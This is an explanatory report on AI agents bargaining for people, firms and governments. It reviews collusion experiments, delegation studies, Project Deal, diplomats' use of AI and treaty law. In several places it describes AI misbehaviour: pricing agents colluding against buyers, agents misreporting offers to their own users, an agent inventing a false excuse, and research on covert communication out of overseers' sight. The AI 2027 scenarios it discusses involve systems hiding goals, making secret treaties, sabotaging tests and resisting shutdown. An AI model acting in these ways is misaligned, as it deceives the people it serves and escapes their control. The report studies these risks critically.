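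| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Provinces often differ in patience and information, so collusion between their delegates may be less stable than collusion between identical agents. But a river may have only two or three provinces, and their delegates can talk, which could make collusion easier. The agents in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

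### When cooperation helps and when it harms

Outside markets, researchers usually treat cooperation between AI agents as a success. Many study it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. But when an opponent switched strategies partway through a game, people adjusted about 24 rounds sooner than the models.

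In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which successful strategies became more common over time. Models from different companies behaved differently across roughly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile opponents, which badly hurt their results. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a betrayal.

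Cooperation can also grow over generations of agents, or fail to. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents decide how much to give one another, with each gift worth more to the receiver than to the giver. The most successful agents survived and passed on their strategies to newcomers. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up much better off than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents.

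Sharing a limited resource proved harder. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues had groups of agents share resources, such as fish in a lake, that would run out if they took too much. Most models used up the resource, and even the best one preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did much better when they could talk to one another. The models in both studies are several generations old.

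A province might conclude that it should choose the most cooperative delegate available. But the same disposition can help or hurt people outside the talks. Suppose the east and west face two decisions that also affect the south. In one, they decide how much water to take from a lake that all three provinces use. In the other, they decide what to charge the south for water. The gains below are invented:

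| Decision | East's gain | West's gain | South's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take as much from the lake as they can | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both limit what they take | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Both compete on price | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Both keep prices high | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The two decisions look the same to the eastern and western delegates, because mutual restraint raises their gains from 1 to 3 in both. But the south gains 3 from restraint at the lake and loses 6 from restraint on price. Training delegates to cooperate more would encourage both kinds of restraint. A better safeguard would be to give the south a delegate, or to require the other two to take into account how their decisions affect it.

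### Delegates that run on the same model

Two provinces might well buy their delegates from the same developer. One might expect copies of a model to collude more easily, since each should find it easier to predict what the other will do. Lee tested this with inexpensive models from four companies, setting their reasoning to the lowest available level. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each combination of models. In the table, 0% means the profits of competition and 100% those of a monopoly:

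| Sellers | Share of possible gain from collusion | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

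The particular models in the market mattered more than whether they were the same. The GPT sellers earned less than competing sellers would have, because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying.

Mixed markets as a whole didn't collude significantly less than same-model ones. Of the seven mixed markets Lee tested, the market with one seller from each company came close to competition, but after correction for multiple tests, none of the seven differed clearly from the same-model markets. Requiring provinces to use different developers would therefore not reliably protect the south.

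Lee also describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest fixed opening price, and its presence tended to keep the market's price up. Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less than Gemini and took more of the profit. If a court punished only the province whose delegate led prices upwards, it might miss the province that benefited most.

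Size differences within one model family also did little to prevent collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and prices were still 21% above the competitive level.

Lee's sellers didn't know which models they faced. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested what happens when a model thinks it is playing against itself. In the game, players choose how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. In the first two of its three experiments, telling a model that it was playing itself, instead of "another AI agent", changed its contributions in five or six of the nine combinations of instructions.

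In the first experiment, playing with a supposed copy led most models to contribute less if they had been told to pursue the common good, and more if they had been told to be selfish. The differences were at most 4 points. Models therefore don't simply favour their copies, at least in this game.

None of these experiments tested copies that represent populations with opposing mandates, so any conclusion about such copies is inference. Copies may find it easier to guess each other's limits, which could speed up honest deals as well as collusion. DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will be similar enough to assume that they reason alike, but that doubt applies less to two copies of one model. A shared developer would also create a risk unrelated to how the delegates treat each other, because one faulty update could suddenly change both sides of a negotiation.

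### Deals against the delegates' own principals

The pricing agents raised prices at buyers' expense to earn more for the firms they represented. There is much less evidence about delegates that cooperate against their own principals. In the experiment by Pan, Lyu and colleagues, some agents misreported the other side's offer to their own user, but they weren't working with the other side's agent. Researchers have also begun to study whether AI agents could communicate in ways their overseers wouldn't notice.

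Such a deal wouldn't require a conspiracy. Suppose both provinces' delegates run on a model that favours widening the river channel, although the residents of both would gain more from the barrier. Each delegate might give up on the barrier early and report that the other side wasn't interested. The reports would match if the governments compared them, because both delegates have the same bias. This too is inference, but the trustee experiment by Fulay and colleagues makes it plausible, since models serving voters' long-term interests moved towards their own default opinions.

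The best-known account of deliberate betrayal is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast written as a story. In it, an American company and its Chinese rival race to build AI systems far more capable than people, and the story has two endings.

In the first, both countries' systems are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend. By 2029, the countries are heavily armed, and the systems propose a treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, would replace them both and help both nations flourish. A merged successor could settle a dispute peacefully, but this one secretly serves the goals of the two systems that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

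In the second ending, only the Chinese system is misaligned. It secretly tells the American system that it doesn't care about China and asks what it would get for cooperating. They agree that the American side will control most of the resources in space and the Chinese system will get the rest. They also write a decoy treaty for the public. Its enforcement mechanism, again called Consensus-1, will secretly enforce the real deal. The American system tells the White House everything, while the Chinese system tells its government only about the decoy. Two years later, the AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government.

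AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel, changes two main assumptions. In the sequel, several American companies are close to the lead, and a misaligned American system called Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies with the Chinese system Deep-2, and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then threaten war and negotiate with Elara-3, an American system loyal to its principals. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25% each.

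Elara-3 accepts a quarter even though its side would probably win a war, because it wants to avoid the deaths and, like the people it represents, dislikes risk. This fits Nash's theory, in which a more risk-averse bargainer gets less. A delegate that shares its population's fear of war may therefore get worse terms than one that doesn't care about deaths.

### How much weight the scenarios can bear

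All three versions assume that at least one delegate has goals of its own and can hide them. They also assume that the AI systems can verify a successor's design while the humans can't, and that governments will replace most of their AI chips with ones that run only that successor. If human inspectors could examine Consensus-1 as thoroughly as the AI systems can, they might find the secret terms. Even the AI systems in the sequel aren't entirely sure that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1.

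The stories also depend on very rapid AI progress. The sequel's author argues that the speed of this progress matters more than when it happens, and that events could unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that much of *AI 2027* is guesswork and that they are much less certain about what happens after 2026. Kokotajlo thinks the sequel's upheaval and treaty are a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggests that the United States might have kept racing or that a world war might have begun. The sequel's author thinks the treaty could just as plausibly collapse, and chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model. One reader objects that the public and the government would care far less about AI than the story assumes, even after deaths in a hospital.

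The recurring secret treaty doesn't amount to three separate pieces of evidence, because the same group produced both works and the sequel took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The sequel's author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations' interests, but found problems with both. The author doesn't know whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something true about the world.

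In the second ending of *AI 2027*, before the secret deal, American diplomats warn China that its system is probably misaligned and offer to prove it. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse to share the system. They agree to run tests that the American system designed, and the Chinese system passes, possibly by sabotaging them. This difficulty doesn't depend on superhuman AI, because a province would have similar reasons to distrust a rival's warning about its delegate. Two provinces could reduce the problem by agreeing, before the talks begin, on an independent inspector for both delegates.

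## What happens when people, firms and governments let AI bargain for them

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance that an AI system would do the bargaining. People who have a choice often prefer to keep control, even when a delegate might get them a better deal.

### A trading game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people recruited online traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately learned what a chip of each colour was worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two separately decided whether to accept. If both accepted, one of them, picked at random, made the trade.

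Good trades move chips to the people who value them most. Suppose a red chip is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben, while a green chip is worth 4 to Ana and 2 to Ben. If Ana swaps three red chips for three green ones, she gains 9 and Ben gains 3. If she instead swaps seven red for five green, she gains 13 and Ben gains 11. In an earlier study of the same game without AI, people favoured cautious one-for-one swaps like the first, which look fair but leave much of the possible gains unclaimed.

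Each group in the new experiment played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each:

- **Adviser:** it suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- **Coach:** it commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- **Delegate:** it made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all three kinds of help. Players could choose not to use it on any turn, and the others couldn't see who was using it. For each kind of help, the table shows how well groups did and how many people said they would choose it if they played again. The result for groups without AI comes from the earlier study.

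| Help available | Share of the possible gain that groups achieved | Would choose it next time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

The most popular kind of AI help did not measurably benefit the groups that had it. Groups with the delegate did best, but their lead over groups without AI could be due to chance. The lead would have been statistically significant if the researchers had tested only the delegate, but it was not after they corrected for testing three kinds of help.

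Those who chose the adviser often mentioned control. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Others rejected AI altogether because they didn't trust it. Their caution was reasonable, since the instructions deliberately left out that the model had outscored people in simulations. The design also put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage, because the model took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, leaving players less time to read its suggestions and decide what to do with them.

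### When one player won't delegate

*Choose Your Agent* argues that a player who refuses to delegate also harms the others, who then receive worse offers. The researchers base this on how much the two sides of each completed trade gained together:

| Help available | Trades proposed with AI | Trades proposed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 3.29 | 3.11 |

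The paper attributes the delegate's advantage to a "human filter" on the AI's advice. When players asked the adviser for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of players changed their offer after hearing from the coach.

The filter can't be the whole explanation. The 158 trades proposed with the adviser's help were nearly as good as the delegate's 160. Most of the difference came from trades that people proposed by themselves, which were much better in the delegate games. Players may have learned from the larger trades the delegates proposed, or they may have handed over the hard turns and kept the easy ones.

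Players who could have used the delegate to make an offer but never did fared slightly better than those who used it. They averaged 21.8% of the group's possible total, against 20.1% for users and 17.9% for players in the groups without AI. This suggests that delegates didn't exploit people who bargained for themselves, and may even have helped them. But the gain for non-users wasn't significant after correction, and skilled bargainers may have been more likely to do without help.

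The experiment therefore doesn't measure the harm from refusing to delegate. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign who must delegate and who can't, then compare how the other players fare. If the benefits do spill over, a province could keep its human envoy and still gain from its neighbours' delegates. The spillover might also depend on secrecy. Players thought they were dealing with people, whereas the parties to a treaty would normally know that AI delegates were involved. *Choose Your Agent* warns that the players might have bargained more defensively if they had known.

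### Fairer, more cooperative and less honest

Earlier experiments used much simpler agents. In the experiment by De Melo and colleagues, people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent, perhaps because they had to decide how to respond to a stingy offer before one could make them angry.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied a collective-risk dilemma, in which group members must together contribute enough to reach a target or risk losing what they have left. The flood barrier would be one if each province chose its payment separately. Groups reached the target more often when members picked a ready-made agent or programmed their own than when they played directly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that this didn't depend on people being unable to change their agents. Participants who could revise their agents between games still aimed for the target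 and reacted less to a bad start than people playing directly.

Success left some members with much more than others. Most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people also preferred direct discussion to an agent that spoke for them. Together with *Choose Your Agent*, these findings suggest fairly consistently that good results alone won't persuade people to delegate.

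Delegation can also make cheating easier. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which people were more likely to behave dishonestly through an agent than in person, and preferred agents whose design let them cheat without explicitly asking for it. Later tests with language models suggested the same. A minister who would never falsely tell a neighbour that the east can't afford more than 20 might happily tell a delegate to "get the lowest price", and the delegate might then lie without being asked to. A mandate could rule this out by stating which claims the delegate may make about its own side, but a government that benefits from vague instructions has little reason to write such a rule.

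In several of the studies in the review, participants also cooperated less with an artificial partner than with a human one and exploited the cooperation they expected from it. A human envoy might therefore bargain harder against a province's AI delegate than against a person.

### A week of real trading

Most of these experiments used invented payoffs, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let AI agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each for less than 10 minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. It could advertise items, haggle and close deals, and it never asked its owner for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way in practice.

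Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know this, or that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their possessions and exchanged them.

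The mixed markets show what a stronger model was worth. The price effects in the table come from 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher, possibly due to chance |

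The differences were large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Liang and Xu found a similar advantage in simulated bargaining, and Project Deal shows that it persists when an agent works from a short interview and has to find its own trading partners.

These price gains came at the other party's expense, so they would largely cancel out if everyone switched to Opus. But each extra deal presumably benefited both parties. Project Deal doesn't show whether a market of stronger agents would complete more deals overall, or whether Opus users reached willing partners before Haiku users did.

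### Unnoticed losses

People with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. Participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if all 28 had chosen at random.

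The participants had the advantage of ranking the results of all four markets side by side, while residents of a province would see only the treaty their delegate signed. But the participants may not have been wrong. A person who got a lamp they loved through Haiku could reasonably prefer it to saving a few dollars on a book through Opus. In a negotiation mainly about money, such as who pays for a barrier, there is less to make up for a worse price.

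Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for an aggressive one. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers received or what buyers paid. Items whose sellers asked for aggressive agents sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and no clear effect remained once Anthropic accounted for this.

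This seems to contradict the MIT competition, where warm and dominant prompts led to quite different results. But entrants there wrote detailed strategies, while most of Project Deal's participants gave a line or two of guidance in a brief interview. Anthropic also made no special effort to make the market competitive, and the traders were colleagues. A government that wants a tough delegate, as the theory of strategic delegation recommends, may not make an agent demand more by telling it to be tough. Changing the valuation or limit in the agent's mandate is more likely to have an effect.

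Short interviews also left gaps in what the agents knew. One employee's agent worked out his taste in snowboards correctly but bought him the exact model he already owned. Similarly, a delegate might learn from surveys that residents want flood protection and pay for a barrier where a new dam already provides it. Another agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a claim that it had been busy moving into a new place. That was harmless, but a false statement about a province's finances could ruin a treaty.

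The participants probably welcomed delegation more than most people would, because they volunteered, worked for the company that makes the models, and traded small items with people they knew. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but the share would probably be lower among the public. These conditions affect the comparison between Opus and Haiku less, because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets.

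### Firms and their suppliers

A large company has more reason to automate its bargaining than a person selling a bicycle, since it may have thousands of contracts too small to be worth a human buyer's time. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf* describes the best-known case, in which Walmart uses a chatbot from Pactum to renegotiate terms with smaller suppliers. Walmart first tried the bot in Canada and now uses it in several countries. The bot reaches a deal in most of its negotiations, with modest but measurable savings.

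Those savings belong to Walmart. Digital Watch gives no figures for them and doesn't say how the suppliers fared. It also doesn't compare the bot's deals with those a human buyer would have made, although for the smallest contracts the realistic alternative may be no negotiation. A saving increases the surplus if it comes from a trade that helps both sides, such as a lower price in return for faster payment, but not if the weaker side simply gave way.

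The conditions also suit a bot unusually well. Walmart is far larger than these suppliers and loses little if one negotiation fails. It can measure success in money and correct the bot's instructions after every hundred deals. Two provinces discussing a barrier have roughly equal power, one chance to get it right, and residents who disagree about what counts as success. The suppliers' position may be more relevant to a small jurisdiction. If a much larger neighbour sent a delegate to hundreds of towns at once, each town would have to decide alone whether to accept, without knowing what the others had been offered.

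According to Digital Watch, jobseekers also ask chatbots for scripts and arguments to use in salary negotiations, and some studies suggest that chatbots recommend lower pay targets to women and minorities than to comparable men. This bias harms users before talks begin by changing what they think is worth asking for. Similarly, if a government asked a model what a poor region could reasonably demand, the model might suggest less than it would for a rich one. A delegate that then obtained everything in its mandate would appear to have succeeded, even if the region could have asked for more.

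### How diplomats use AI

Governments have so far described AI as something that helps their negotiators prepare. In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, gave reporters an unusually direct account, which the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ published as *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). He said a negotiator can give a model the relevant data and ask what an agreement might look like, then ask how to make the draft reflect Russia's position more fully and argue for it better. He also said that people must always check the output.

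Dmitriev didn't name a negotiation in which he had done this, and he was also promoting Russian models, which he said could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough". АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) points out that it isn't clear which model he meant, because he had recently described discussing Russia with Grok, an American model. The choice of model matters for security because a negotiator who asks for help improving a draft may have to reveal which terms are essential, and a rival with access to those requests could infer the least the negotiator would accept.

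Dmitriev's second question also shows a weakness in this way of working. If both sides ask their models to make a draft more favourable to them, the drafts will move apart. A model could instead look for terms both sides prefer, but it would need to know something about what the other side wants.

Some climate negotiators have used AI in this more cooperative way. *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (World Economic Forum, 2025) describes a July 2025 session in Bonn where AI helped negotiators from nine African countries set out their priorities, find common ground and agree on positions faster. Briman and colleagues simulated a similar process, the early stage of forming a coalition, with an AI mediator, but in Bonn people represented the countries and decided what to accept.

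Small delegations may have the most to gain from AI, since they can't send an expert to every meeting or read every document. In *Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow* (2025), from the UN's Internet Governance Forum, a developer described building a negotiation tool for the next UN climate conference with German federal ministries and GIZ, Germany's development agency. The developers planned to make it open source to help countries negotiate on more equal terms. Even with a free tool available, large countries can still afford better models, private data and staff who know how to use them.

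American diplomats have been building their own AI tools. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) describes a six-hour event where ten teams built ten usable tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. One officer used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a speech, summarise diplomatic cables and draft strategic recommendations, and finished several days' work in an afternoon. The article also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which people who used AI reported saving only 5.4% of their time. The State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people to use generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, and its internal chatbot, StateChat, is used across the department.

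### What practitioners report

At a panel organised by the Geneva Graduate Institute, the negotiation specialist Claude Bruderlein, citing his team's survey, said that more diplomats use AI every year. He expects a large majority to use it by 2027, and predicts that those who do will outperform those who don't if they have proper training. The survey counts users but provides little evidence about bargaining itself, and it doesn't show whether those users got better agreements.

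Bruderlein also sits on the steering committee of the AI Negotiation Forum, which surveyed negotiators, mediators and diplomats in October and November 2026 about how AI affects their tasks, judgement and organisations. The forum plans to discuss the findings in January 2027.

There are firmer numbers for humanitarian workers, who often have to negotiate for access to people in need. In January 2026, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space surveyed 1,729 of them in more than 120 countries. The survey found that 95% had used AI for work and about three quarters used it at least weekly. But only 9% said their organisation had integrated AI widely, and fewer than one in four said it had a formal AI policy. The survey covered humanitarian workers in general, so it doesn't show how many used AI to negotiate. It does suggest that staff can bring AI into an organisation's decisions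 well before the organisation has decided how they may use it.

The same could happen in a foreign ministry. A government that never appoints an AI delegate could still come to rely on one informally if officials who are short of time send out what the model drafts. In *Choose Your Agent*, players who asked the adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. But when players with the coach responded to other people's offers, they kept their original decision to accept or reject 96% of the time, even when the coach disagreed. If diplomats behave similarly, AI will influence what governments propose before it influences what they agree to. Proposals still matter a great deal, because a legislature that can only approve or reject a treaty never votes on the drafts its negotiators didn't put forward.

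### Who can bind a government

In all of these accounts, a person still makes the decision that binds the government. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* expects this to continue in the short term, with AI remaining "exclusively a powerful tool in the hands of diplomats". Public accounts can't rule out that some agency's software has concluded a minor contract by itself, but that would be closer to Walmart's use of a bot than to a treaty between populations.

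Governments are starting to consider how much authority to give software. In September 2026, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government published *Governing with agentic AI*. The group consists of officials from several countries in and around the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The article describes systems that plan their own steps while a person sets the goal and the boundaries, much as a mandate does. The officials warn that these systems are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The article expresses its authors' views, not the OECD's, and sets no rules. It is mainly about services such as benefits and licences, where a government deals with its own residents. A resident wrongly refused a benefit can appeal to a court, but a province that regrets a treaty has to persuade the other side to change it.

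Existing treaty law assumes a human representative. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers agreements between states, allows heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers to commit their countries because of the office they hold. Others generally need a document called full powers, which names "a person or persons" to represent the state. If someone without authority agrees to a treaty, the agreement has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. An AI delegate's acceptance would probably be treated the same way, so the government would still have to approve the deal.

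The Convention also has a rule about secret limits that would matter if states ever gave AI delegates full authority. If a representative exceeds a specific restriction, the state can't use that to escape the treaty unless it told the other states about the restriction beforehand. Suppose the eastern province were a country whose delegate had a private limit of 45 and agreed to pay 48. The east would have to pay. It could protect itself by disclosing the limit, but the west would then have a strong reason to demand 45. Requiring ratification avoids this problem, because the east can keep its limit secret during the talks and still reject a payment of 48.

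In November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both countries keep to it, either could still use an AI delegate in trade or climate talks. The agreement also leaves open how much a person must do. An officer would be taking part in the decision whether they had thirty seconds to approve a model's recommendation or a day to question it.

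*Choose Your Agent* proposes a compromise between advice and full delegation, in which the AI system acts unless its user objects within a set period. An eastern delegate's deal could take effect after 30 days unless the legislature voted against it. The legislature could then stop a bad treaty without having to debate every minor change to a water schedule. The researchers haven't tested the idea, and warn that users who feel they must check everything will lose the time they hoped to save. If the legislature checked nothing, its delegate could bind the province to deals that no legislator had reviewed.
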